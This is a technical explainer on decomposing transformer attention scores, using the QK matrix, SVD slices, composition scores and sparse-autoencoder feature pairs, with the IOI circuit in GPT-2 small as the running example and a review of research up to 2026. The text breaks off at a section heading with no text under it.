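# Decomposing attention scores to find what drives attention patterns in transformers

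## What an attention score is and how it splits exactly

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Information passes between tokens only through the model's attention heads. For each pair of tokens, a head computes a number called the attention score, and the scores determine how much one token draws on another. Decomposing an attention score means writing it as a sum of smaller numbers, each with an origin that a researcher can name, such as an earlier part of the model or a recognisable property of the text. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, to explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

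Most of a transformer's computation is non-linear, so plain algebra cannot divide an output among its causes. An attention score is simpler. It is two vectors multiplied together with a fixed matrix between them, and such a product expands exactly into a sum, in several ways. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote attention in this form and introduced the QK circuit (Q for query, K for key), the part of a head that computes scores. They noted that much of the mathematics was already implicit in earlier work and saw their contribution as using it to take models apart.

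### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up the token in a table called the embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is a standard test subject for this kind of research, the vector has 768 numbers. It then passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token position separately. Each of these components reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, which are called the upstream components of whatever reads the stream next.

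The 768 coordinates have no meaning individually. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent a recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name". It is a working hypothesis, though a productive one, that models store concepts as directions. A circuit is a set of components, and the links between them, that together carry out a task.

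An attention head has two separable jobs, selecting where to take information from and determining what to take. The attention score concerns only the first. The head multiplies the residual vector of the token that receives information (the destination token) by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the residual vector of each token that might supply information (a source token) by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key. In GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 numbers each. The attention score is the dot product of the query and key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, but not to later ones, because the model sets those scores to minus infinity.

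Softmax then turns the scores for one destination into attention weights. If source $j$ has score $s_j$ and keys have $r$ entries, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\sqrt{r}}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\sqrt{r}}}.$$

The weights for one destination sum to 1. The head uses them to average the information from the source tokens, then adds the result to the residual stream at the destination. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in the row changes none of them. In GPT-2 small, where $\sqrt{r}=8$, a token that scores 8 points higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head must always put weight somewhere. When nothing in the text matches, heads in GPT-2 normally put their weight on the first token.

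### The standard test case

Much of the research on attention scores uses a single small task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. On 100,000 examples built from 15 sentence templates, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's average probability was 49%.

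Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The usual notation gives layer then head, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) later used the duplicate-token and previous-token heads named in this table as examples.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What their output does |
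|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | include 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | marks the name as a repeat |
| Previous token | include 4.11 | from each token to the one before it | copies information about the first "John" onto the next word |
| Induction | two main heads | from the second "John" to the word after the first | marks the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the last word to the second "John" | lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
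| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the last word to "Mary" | raises the prediction "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from the last word to "Mary" | lowers the prediction "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads | varies | takes over when researchers disable the name movers |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so the model's answer depends on whether "Mary" or "John" gets the higher attention score at the final "to". Wang and colleagues traced the difference in scores to what the four S-inhibition heads write into the residual stream at that position, which changes the name movers' queries. Part of what these heads write concerns the identity of the repeated name, and a more influential part concerns its position in the sentence. Interventions on whole heads showed which heads affected the name movers'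 attention, but not which part of a head's 768-number output was responsible. Score decomposition tries to identify that part.

The indirect object identification (IOI) task needs far fewer components than GPT-2 small uses for it. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names and six-token sequences. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLP reached perfect accuracy, while a model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. Only 60 sequences exist in this version and every training batch contained all of them, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle names missing from training. Adhikari suggests that a model trained on general language may solve IOI in a roundabout way because it uses the same components for many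 other tasks. This matters when the GPT-2 circuit is used as a benchmark, because it is one model's solution and probably more complicated than the task requires.

### The score as a bilinear form

Write $x$ for the residual vector at the destination and $y$ for the one at the source. The query is $W_Q^\top x$ and the key is $W_K^\top y$, so their dot product is

$$\text{score} = x^\top W_Q W_K^\top\, y = x^\top \Omega\, y, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

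The query and key no longer appear separately. Each head has one matrix, the QK matrix $\Omega$, which takes two residual vectors and returns a score. Elhage and colleagues call this a horribly inefficient way to run a model, but it helps with analysis because it removes an intermediate step that has no meaning by itself.

The expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed and linear in $y$ when $x$ is fixed. For example, if $x = x_1 + x_2$, then $x^\top\Omega y = x_1^\top\Omega y + x_2^\top\Omega y$. Every exact split of a score uses only this property.

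$\Omega$ also has low rank. In GPT-2 small it is a 768-by-768 matrix, but it is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. On both the query and key sides, at least 704 dimensions of the residual stream therefore have no effect on a given head's score, and an upstream component can write a large vector in those dimensions without changing the score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) treats the same object as a joint space shared by queries and keys, in which a high score arises when features on the two sides align in a low-rank subspace.

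### Three exact splits

The most direct split is by upstream component. The residual vector at the destination is already a sum, $x = \sum_i o_i$, where $o_i$ is what component $i$ wrote there. Substituting gives

$$x^\top\Omega y = \sum_i o_i^\top\,\Omega\, y,$$

one contribution per component. The same expansion works on the source side, or on both at once, which yields a term for every pair of writers. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, and they named the two ways in which an earlier head can enter a later head's score: Q-composition when its output feeds the query, K-composition when it feeds the key. (V-composition, the remaining kind, changes what a head moves and leaves the score alone.)

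Induction heads are Elhage and colleagues' main example. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the current token is "Aunt" and "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, the head attends to "Sally". A match between the two tokens' own embeddings could not produce this behaviour, because "Sally" does not resemble "Aunt". The term responsible pairs the embedding at the destination with the output of a previous-token head at the source. The previous-token head has already copied "Aunt" onto the position of "Sally", and the QK matrix matches that copy with the "Aunt" at the destination. In the two-layer attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, composition served mainly to build induction heads.

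Splitting a score by component identifies only the last component to write the information. If head 8.6 contributes to a score in layer 9, the information in its output may have come from a duplicate-token head in layer 3, but the split attributes all of it to 8.6. Tracing the information further back requires decomposing 8.6's own attention scores and the content it moved in the same way.

The second way of splitting leaves the vectors whole and breaks up the matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

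$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Here the $u_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the $v_k$ are too, and the strengths $\sigma_k$ are non-negative numbers in descending order. Putting this into the score gives

$$x^\top\Omega y = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot y).$$

Each term belongs to one pair of singular directions, $u_k$ on the query side and $v_k$ on the key side. Its value is the destination vector's component along $u_k$ times the source vector's component along $v_k$, scaled by $\sigma_k$. GPT-2 small has 64 such terms per score. Franco and Crovella, who built a tracing method on this sum, call each matrix $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ an orthogonal slice.

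The SVD eliminates cross terms. With an arbitrary set of 64 perpendicular directions on each side, any query-side direction could interact with any key-side direction, and a score would have 4,096 terms. In the singular basis, each direction interacts with exactly one partner, leaving 64 terms. A large $\sigma_k$ does not guarantee a large contribution, because the contribution also depends on how far the tokens extend along the two directions. A pair with a small $\sigma_k$ can dominate when the tokens extend far along its directions. When two pairs have nearly equal $\sigma_k$, their individual directions are poorly determined, and only the plane they span on each side is well determined.

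For the third split, suppose someone has a dictionary of features and can write each residual vector as a combination of them. Researchers usually obtain the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. With activations $a_i$ and feature directions $f_i$ on the destination side, and $b_j$ and $g_j$ on the source side, the score contains a term

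$$a_i\, b_j\; f_i^\top\Omega\, g_j$$

for every pair of active features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call these QK attributions and list them in order of size. In some heads that carry information from one token to the next, for example, the large terms pair a "first name" feature at the destination with a "title preceding name" feature at the source, active on words like "Aunt" or "Mr.". The dictionary never reproduces a residual vector perfectly, so the expansion also carries a constant and an error vector on each side. With those included the terms add up to the score exactly. Drop them and the split becomes an approximation, whose quality depends on the dictionary.

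These ways of splitting a score can be combined. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two together, treating each upstream component writing in each singular direction as a separate candidate cause. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 119 upstream components (108 heads, 9 MLPs, and the token and position embeddings), so splitting one side of a score this way gives 119 × 64 = 7,616 terms. Splitting both sides by upstream component gives about 900,000. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives evidence that a head's singular vectors tend to align with the features that matter to it, provided the model represents those features linearly.

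Exactness doesn't guarantee that a split is useful, because any set of vectors that add up to $x$ gives contributions that sum to the score. For example, splitting the destination vector into twenty random pieces would give twenty contributions that sum exactly to the score. For a split to be useful, its pieces must also correspond to something meaningful, and few enough of them must matter for a person to read the result.

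### A worked example

As an example, consider a residual stream with three coordinates and a head whose QK matrix is diagonal, weighting coordinate 1 by 4, coordinate 2 by 1, and coordinate 3 by 0. Because the matrix is diagonal, its singular direction pairs are the first two coordinate axes, each paired with itself.

The destination vector is (2.5, 1, 5). Two upstream components produced it: the first wrote (2, 0, 5) and the second wrote (0.5, 1, 0). The source vector is (2, −2, 3). By singular direction the score is

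$$4\times 2.5\times 2 \;+\; 1\times 1\times(-2) \;=\; 20 - 2 \;=\; 18.$$

Coordinate 3 holds the largest number in both vectors but adds nothing to the score, because the head does not read it. A plain dot product of the two vectors gives 5 − 2 + 15 = 18, which happens to be the same total, but it wrongly attributes 15 of the 18 to coordinate 3.

If we split the score by writer, the first component contributes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the second contributes 4 × 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 2. The total is again 18.

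A feature dictionary could split the same score differently. Suppose the destination is one unit of a feature along (1, 1, 0) plus five units of a feature along (0.3, 0, 1), and the source is two units of (1, −1, 0) plus three units of (0, 0, 1). The pair (1, 1, 0) with (1, −1, 0) contributes 6, the pair (0.3, 0, 1) with (1, −1, 0) contributes 12, and both pairs that involve (0, 0, 1) contribute zero. So 20 − 2, 16 + 2 and 6 + 12 are all correct splits of the same score, 18. The 6 in the last sum is itself 8 − 2, because both of its features have components along both singular directions, so the split into feature pairs hides some cancellation.

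A competing source token, (2, 1, 0), scores 20 + 1 = 21. Splitting the scores by both writer and direction shows where its lead comes from.

| Contribution | Source (2, −2, 3) | Rival (2, 1, 0) | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer, direction 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| First writer, direction 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second writer, direction 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Second writer, direction 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
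| Score | 18 | 21 | 3 |

If these are the only two source tokens, softmax gives the rival about 89% of the attention and the original source 11% (after dividing the scores by $\sqrt{2}$, since this head has two dimensions). The entire preference comes from the smallest entries in the table. Direction 1 adds 20 points to each token's score, so it doesn't affect which one gets more attention. Deleting direction 2 would make the weights 50–50. The first writer, which supplies 16 of the original 18 points, also doesn't affect the choice.

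A term can dominate an attention score and still have no effect on where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limitation. The terms of a single score do not explain how tokens compete for attention, and finding the inhibitory effects that decide this competition still takes manual inspection. One remedy is to decompose relative attention instead of the raw score. Relative attention is a source token's score minus the average score of the other source tokens.

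### Layer normalisation, bias and position

Real models complicate the formula $x^\top\Omega y$ in three places. The score still splits exactly in each case, but papers handle these complications differently, which affects how far their results can be compared.

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. This subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and adds a learned offset. All of these steps except the division are fixed linear or affine operations, so researchers fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division depends on the token, but it rescales the whole vector by a single number, which is known once the model has run on a text. Franco and Crovella multiply each upstream component's output by that same number, so the contributions add up to the rescaled vector.

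The scaling factor, however, depends on everything in the residual stream. Removing one component changes the standard deviation, which slightly rescales all the other contributions. The split is therefore exact for the actual run, but only approximate for a run with a component removed. Elhage and colleagues add that the scaling makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different sets of layers.

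Bias terms are constants that some models add to queries and keys. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ the score becomes

$$(W_Q^\top x + b_Q)\cdot(W_K^\top y + b_K),$$

which expands into the original bilinear term, a term in $x$ alone, a term in $y$ alone and a constant. In GPT-2 the constant and the term in $x$ alone are the same for every source token, so softmax cancels them, and only the term in $y$ can change where the head attends. It acts as a standing preference for certain source tokens whatever the destination contains.

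To get back to a single matrix, Franco and Crovella append an extra coordinate, fixed at 1, to every residual vector, a technique Elhage and colleagues had mentioned in passing. The biases then become an extra row and column of $\Omega$, which grows to 769 by 769 in GPT-2 small but still has a rank of at most 64. To isolate the part of a residual vector that a head reads, they append the 1, project, and drop the last coordinate.

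Position is the third complication. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, so position is one more thing in the residual stream and needs no special treatment. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and each key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their rotations, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are. Written out for tokens at positions $d$ and $s$, it is

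$$x^\top W_Q\, R_d R_s^\top\, W_K^\top y,$$

where $R_d$ and $R_s$ are rotations of the 64-dimensional space (or whatever size the head has). The rotations sit in the middle, between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, which means that a different QK matrix applies at every distance. An earlier version of the Boston University group's tracing method accepted this and used position-specific matrices, each with its own singular directions. A direction pair found at a distance of three tokens then had no counterpart at a distance of four.

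Franco and colleagues removed the problem in 2026 by changing the token vectors and leaving the matrix alone. For bias, they look for a vector $c_d$ in the residual stream that $W_Q$ converts into exactly $b_Q$, and a vector $c_s$ that $W_K$ converts into $b_K$. The score is then $(x+c_d)^\top\Omega\,(y+c_s)$, with the plain $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$ in the middle. For RoPE they construct matrices $M_d$ and $M_s$ that act on the full residual vector and have the same effect as rotating the query or key afterwards:

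$$M_d = W_Q R_d W_Q^{\dagger} \quad\text{and}\quad M_s = \big(W_K R_s W_K^{\dagger}\big)^\top,$$

where † marks the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The score becomes $(x^\top M_d)\,\Omega\,(M_s y)$, and models with both features, such as Pythia, get both treatments. A companion note, *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, puts it as a matter of order: shifting or rotating first and projecting second lands on the same point as projecting first and shifting or rotating second.

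The construction requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full column rank, meaning that none of their 64 columns is a linear combination of the others. Then $W_Q^\dagger W_Q$ is the identity and the added factors cancel. Without full column rank, some biases and some rotated queries would have no counterpart in the residual stream. In practice, the columns also can't be nearly dependent, because the pseudoinverse would then magnify rounding errors. The usual measure of this is the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Franco and colleagues found it below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far lower. These values are comfortably low, but all three models are fairly small, and anyone applying the method to another model would have to check again.

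Because each head has a single matrix, one SVD works for every position and every text. The score can also still be split by upstream component, since shifts and rotations act on a sum term by term, with the bias treated as one more component. For a model with biases, however, the 2024 and 2026 conventions produce different singular directions. The 2024 convention decomposes the enlarged matrix, so its directions partly reflect the bias, while the 2026 convention decomposes $W_Q W_K^\top$ alone. The terms add up to the score under both conventions, but the individual terms differ, so the number of directions that matter may differ too.

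### What "sparse" refers to

The literature uses the word "sparse" for at least four separate things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A head's attention over tokens is sparse when it puts most of its weight on one or a few source tokens. Franco and Crovella call a head "firing" when a single source token receives more than 50% of the weight, and they mostly restrict their analysis to such cases. Engineers also use "sparse attention" to describe models that skip most token pairs to save computation, and "dense attention" for the opposite.

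An attention score is sparse in its terms when a few of them supply most of the score, or most of its lead over competing scores. The phrase "sparse attention decomposition" refers to this sparsity when the terms are pairs of singular directions. The sparsity is a finding about trained models on actual text, and the algebra does not require it.

Feature activations are sparse when only a few features from a large dictionary are active on a given token. Here, they are sparse because researchers train the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

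Finally, weights can be sparse, meaning that most entries of the model's matrices are zero. The matrix in the worked example has two nonzero entries out of nine.

None of these implies another. Head 3.0 in GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token head, can put most of its attention on one token even when many directions contribute to the score, as one might expect of a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical in every respect. A score can also be sparse when the weights are not. If we rotate the toy residual stream to an oblique angle, and the matrix with it, the matrix's nine entries will generally all be nonzero, but the singular strengths will still be 4, 1 and 0, and the score will still be 20 − 2.

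## What can be read from the weights without running the model

All of the splits above needed the residual vectors of actual tokens, which exist only once the model has processed a text. Training alone fixes the QK matrix $\Omega$, a head's singular direction pairs, the directions in which earlier heads write, and (given a dictionary) how strongly any two features would interact. A researcher can compute all of these once for every head, without choosing test sentences that might leave out the kind of text where the head matters most. They show what a head could respond to, but the evidence is mixed on how much of this happens on real text.

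### Composition scores

An earlier head can change a later head's attention only through what it writes to the residual stream. Let $A = W_V W_O$ be the earlier head's output-value matrix, where $W_V$ determines what the head copies from a source token and $W_O$ determines which directions of the residual stream receive it. A source vector $z$ arrives at the destination as $z^\top A$, scaled by the attention weight. Through the query, it contributes a term proportional to $z^\top A\,\Omega\,y$ to the later head's score. If $A$ writes only into directions that $\Omega$ maps to zero, then $A\Omega = 0$, and the earlier head cannot affect the later head through its query on any text.

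Elhage and colleagues turned this into a number, the composition score:

$$\text{CS}(A,\Omega)=\frac{\lVert A\,\Omega\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert \Omega\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For K-composition, the product in the numerator is $\Omega A^\top$. Two unrelated random matrices of GPT-2 small's size would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

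The score was useful in toy models, but in GPT-2 small it is mostly noise. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed it for heads that Wang and colleagues had already shown to interact, and these pairs did not reliably outscore random ones. The algebra suggests a reason. SVD splits $A$ into 64 rank-one slices $\sigma_k a_k b_k^\top$, each of which reads along $a_k$ and writes along $b_k$. A slice's own composition score is $c_k = \lVert b_k^\top\Omega\rVert / \lVert\Omega\rVert_F$ (its strength $\sigma_k$ cancels), and the whole head's score is an average of these:

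$$\text{CS}(A,\Omega)^2=\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,c_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

If one of 64 equally strong slices scores 0.10 and the rest score 0.04, the whole head scores 0.042, so the average hides the one slice that carries the message.

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each slice separately. They name a slice by adding a third number to its head's name, counting from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest slice of head 8.6. Its composition score with the name mover head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for that head's slices. The other three S-inhibition heads also have a single dominant slice. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the S-inhibition heads through two slices, but this is V-composition, which does not affect their attention scores.

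The method failed on the key side. Head 4.11 (previous token) feeds the keys of head 5.5 (induction) in the IOI circuit, but no slice of 4.11 stood out. A plausible guess is that induction would need many directions because it has to match the identity of any token in the vocabulary, whereas "avoid the first name" needs only one. Merullo and colleagues tested only this one K-composition link.

They then tested whether the slices affect attention. Deleting the top-scoring slice from one S-inhibition head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for "Mary" (its attention weight on "Mary" minus its weight on the first "John") by 7–14%, though deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. In a second test, they replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of the slice's write direction $b_k$. Raising or lowering the multiple shifted 9.9's attention between the first name and the second, regardless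 of which name was in which position. The slice carries information about position, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that position was the more influential part of the S-inhibition signal.

### A test on recalling lists

If a few directions act as a pointer to a position, they should have trouble distinguishing many positions. Merullo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a shopping-list task. The first sentence lists several objects, the second repeats all but one of them in shuffled order, and the model must name the missing one. The researchers made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The model's accuracy falls quickly as the list grows, and it tends to name the last item whether or not that is correct.

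One slice could steer head 9.9 only to the first and last items in the list. So they took three slices from the S-inhibition heads, tried every combination of settings on a grid, and recorded which item 9.9 attended to most. The three-dimensional space divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. Each extra item added a wedge and narrowed the middle ones, and at around nine or ten items the wedges began to break up.

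Setting the three slices to the region that matched the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on three-item lists. On eight-item lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items. The experimenters had to know the answer's position to choose the region, so the intervention is not a fix for the model. But it shows that directions found in the weights control retrieval on a task other than the one where these heads were first noticed, though less well as the list grows. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also get worse on longer lists, but more slowly. It is unknown whether the same mechanism is responsible in those models.

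### Giving singular directions a meaning

A composition score shows that two heads are connected but does not identify the content of the connection. To find the content, Millidge and Black (2022) multiplied each singular vector of a weight matrix by the matrix that the model uses to convert residual vectors into token predictions, and read off the tokens with the highest values. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, they judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors interpretable. One late head, for example, had separate singular vectors for journals, recordings and social media. The strongest singular vector of a matrix was usually an exception, and its highest-scoring tokens were very common words.

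These were output-value and MLP matrices. The same procedure worked much less well on QK matrices. The proposed explanation is that QK matching is often syntactic. An induction head has to work for any token, so the directions it uses for matching have no topic that a list of tokens could reveal.

Even for output-value matrices, the result depends on depth. *Traveling Words* (2023) repeated the analysis with both sets of singular vectors and found no interpretable head in layer 0 and only one in layer 5, with tokens about politics and chemistry. Later data-free methods have kept to the same kinds of matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) factorises the output-value matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* factorises MLP weights.

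A direction in $\Omega$ also has a partner, and a list of tokens for one side ignores it. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, studied the pairs. Vision transformers process patches of an image in place of words, and a long-standing view holds that their patches attend to similar patches, which groups the parts of an object together. If so, $u_k$ and $v_k$ should point the same way. For 16 models, Pan and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between the partners, weighted by singular value:

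$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot v_k)}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

A value of 1 means that each direction in the attending token raises the attention score for tokens containing the same direction, and 0 means that it raises the score for tokens containing an unrelated one. The numerator equals the trace of $\Omega$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), so the measure is unaffected when near-equal singular values leave individual directions poorly determined.

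The average is generally high in early layers and falls with depth. Early layers mostly group similar patches, and later ones increasingly connect a patch to different things around it. In several models, including the DINO and DeiT families, the average rises again in the last few layers.

Pan and colleagues also measured attention directly, on 2,001 photographs that each contain one odd object among similar ones. In most models, attention stayed within the same kind of object in early layers and spread to the background and other objects in later ones. The most persuasive case is SimMIM, a model trained to reconstruct masked parts of images. Its later layers favour similar patches according to both the weights and the measured attention, and this preference disappears from both after fine-tuning on classification. So a measure computed from the weights alone tracked the model's actual attention,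 at least at the level of whole layers.

Pan and colleagues still needed images to interpret individual pairs. They coloured each image by how far its patches extended along $u_k$ and along $v_k$, and many pairs then appeared to represent relations, such as one part of an object to another or foreground to background. Their weighting assumes that stronger pairs matter more. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) supports this assumption for a supervised vision transformer, where a few top pairs accounted for most of the query-key interaction on real images.

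### A table of feature potentials

Sparse autoencoders offer another set of directions to put through $\Omega$, and these come with some prospect of a label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take the direction that each feature writes into the residual stream, apply the next layer's normalisation, and multiply by a head's query and key weights. Feature $i$ then has a query vector $q_i$ and feature $j$ a key vector $k_j$, and

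$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

is the score that the pair would produce if $i$ were present at the destination and $j$ at the source. Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a key. Apart from the scaling, this is the feature-pair term from the third exact split with the activations left out. For a dictionary of 16,000 features, each head has a table of 256 million such potentials.

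An informal earlier version of such a table covers one layer of the open model Gemma 2 2B. Many of the largest entries paired a feature with itself. In one head, they also came in blocks of four. For example, "legal terms" attracted "legal terms", "structured data" attracted "structured data", and each repelled the other with almost the same strength (all four values were between 0.31 and 0.34 in size). A single singular direction pair would produce this pattern if the two features lay at its opposite ends. Many other entries made no evident sense, partly because the automatic feature labels were poor. The calculation also ignored position.

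Liu and Deng look for features that have a strong effect on attention in Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Llama-3.1-8B, rather than trying to read individual entries. Since only differences within a row matter, they apply softmax to each row, treating every feature in the dictionary as a token that could be attended to. A feature is a "query specialist" if its ten highest-scoring keys receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one head. It is a "key hub" if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds appear at every depth in all three models. Each head has few of these features, but the total is large because most of them specialise in only a few heads.

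Two patterns appear across layers, and the first is much better evidence than the second. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls with a period of two layers, which matches Gemma-2's alternation between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Llama has neither this alternation nor the two-layer period. The second pattern is in the average potential before softmax, which is negative in Gemma's early and late layers and positive in the middle, but negative almost everywhere in Llama. Liu and Deng explain Llama's signs by noting that softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row. But the quantity they plot is built from row averages, so the same objection applies to Gemma's curve.

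The features that matter most to attention often lack an obvious topic. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if it promotes a coherent cluster of tokens, which about a quarter of Gemma's features do. In most Gemma layers, these features had lower potentials than the rest, and fewer of them reached the top of the range. This fits Millidge and Black's trouble with QK matrices, since a direction can affect attention without corresponding to any set of words. In Llama's early layers, however, features that respond to particular input tokens can have higher potentials than the others.

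To test the classification, Liu and Deng removed features from the running model. Deleting a query specialist changed the flagged head's attention far more than deleting an equally large control feature active at the same position, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. For key hubs, the ratios ran from 9 to 37. These effects are large, but the conditions were favourable because each feature was tested on the text that activates it most. The results also validate only the category, not the table, because the change in the attention row after a query specialist is removed doesn't establish that the head had been attending to the partners with the highest potentials.

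The simulated attention may also be too sharp, because normalising a feature by itself stretches it to the full length of a residual vector, whereas in a real token it shares that length with many other features. Liu and Deng report that the depth profiles hold under much looser thresholds, so the extra sharpness probably affects the number of specialists more than where they occur.

### Strong channels that text leaves idle

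A high composition score doesn't show that a slice affects a head's behavior on a given task. In Merullo and colleagues' search, 8.3.0 has the highest composition score with 9.9 of all the slices in layers before 9, at 0.117, about three times the level expected by chance. But it isn't part of the IOI circuit, and deleting it changes 9.9's preference for "Mary" by less than 0.01.

On other text, head 8.3 does have a function. After "I see the pork. I am eating", it attends to "pork", but it mostly stops if the verb is "drinking". Over 84 such pairs, nouns that suited the verb received about 35% of its attention and unsuitable ones about 5%. But on web text chosen to activate the head, adding a large multiple of the slice's write direction had a small and inconsistent effect, raising 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 attended to from 9% to only 12%. The strongest connection in the weights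 was therefore unused on one task and had only a modest effect on another. Merullo and colleagues also showed that composition scores could recover much of the IOI circuit from weights alone, but they began from a slice they already knew mattered and judged by eye which heads stood out. Someone without that knowledge would have found 8.3.0 first.

Singular values are also an unreliable guide to which slices of a head matter. Head 9.9's preference for "Mary" fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when Merullo and colleagues reduced each S-inhibition head to its best-composing slice, and to 0.04 when they instead kept only the slice with the largest singular value.

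In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in $\Omega$ itself. Softmax cancels the contribution of any direction pair along which all source tokens extend equally far, however large its singular value $\sigma_k$. They therefore ranked pairs by singular value times the typical variation of real tokens along the two directions. They then deleted the lowest-ranked pairs and compared the model's performance with what it achieved when pairs were ranked by singular value alone. In the middle layers of RoBERTa-base, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about news articles, ranking by singular value alone left about ten more pairs per head, but the model scored only 20.73 out of 100. It scored 59.77 with the ranking that used data and 70.81 when intact. In an image classifier, the gap between the two rankings was under one point, so the harm from ranking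 by singular value alone varies a great deal between models.

Their formula also gives zero importance to a pair along which queries are constant but keys vary, although such a pair still favours some source tokens over others. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared transformer weight matrices with random ones and found learned structure among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The corresponding directions overlapped with directions prominent in the model's activations, so dropping the directions with the smallest singular values by default is also risky.

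Rotary position encoding limits what the weights alone can show about how a head matches directions. Merullo and colleagues regarded it as an obstacle to computing query and key composition at all, but Sanyal and colleagues point out that a head reads the same residual directions at every distance, and only the matching between query-side and key-side directions changes. A claim that a head cannot read a direction therefore holds at every distance, while a pairing taken from the unrotated $\Omega$ is strictly correct only for a token attending to itself. The same restriction applies to Liu and Deng's potentials, which contain no rotation even though Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 both use rotary encoding.

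Averaging over data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sanyal and colleagues rank each head's pairs of directions once, over a whole calibration set, but a pair's contribution changes with the destination and source tokens. A pair ranked near the bottom can determine the score for particular tokens, so tracing methods choose directions separately for each pair of tokens.

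## How few directions account for a score in trained models

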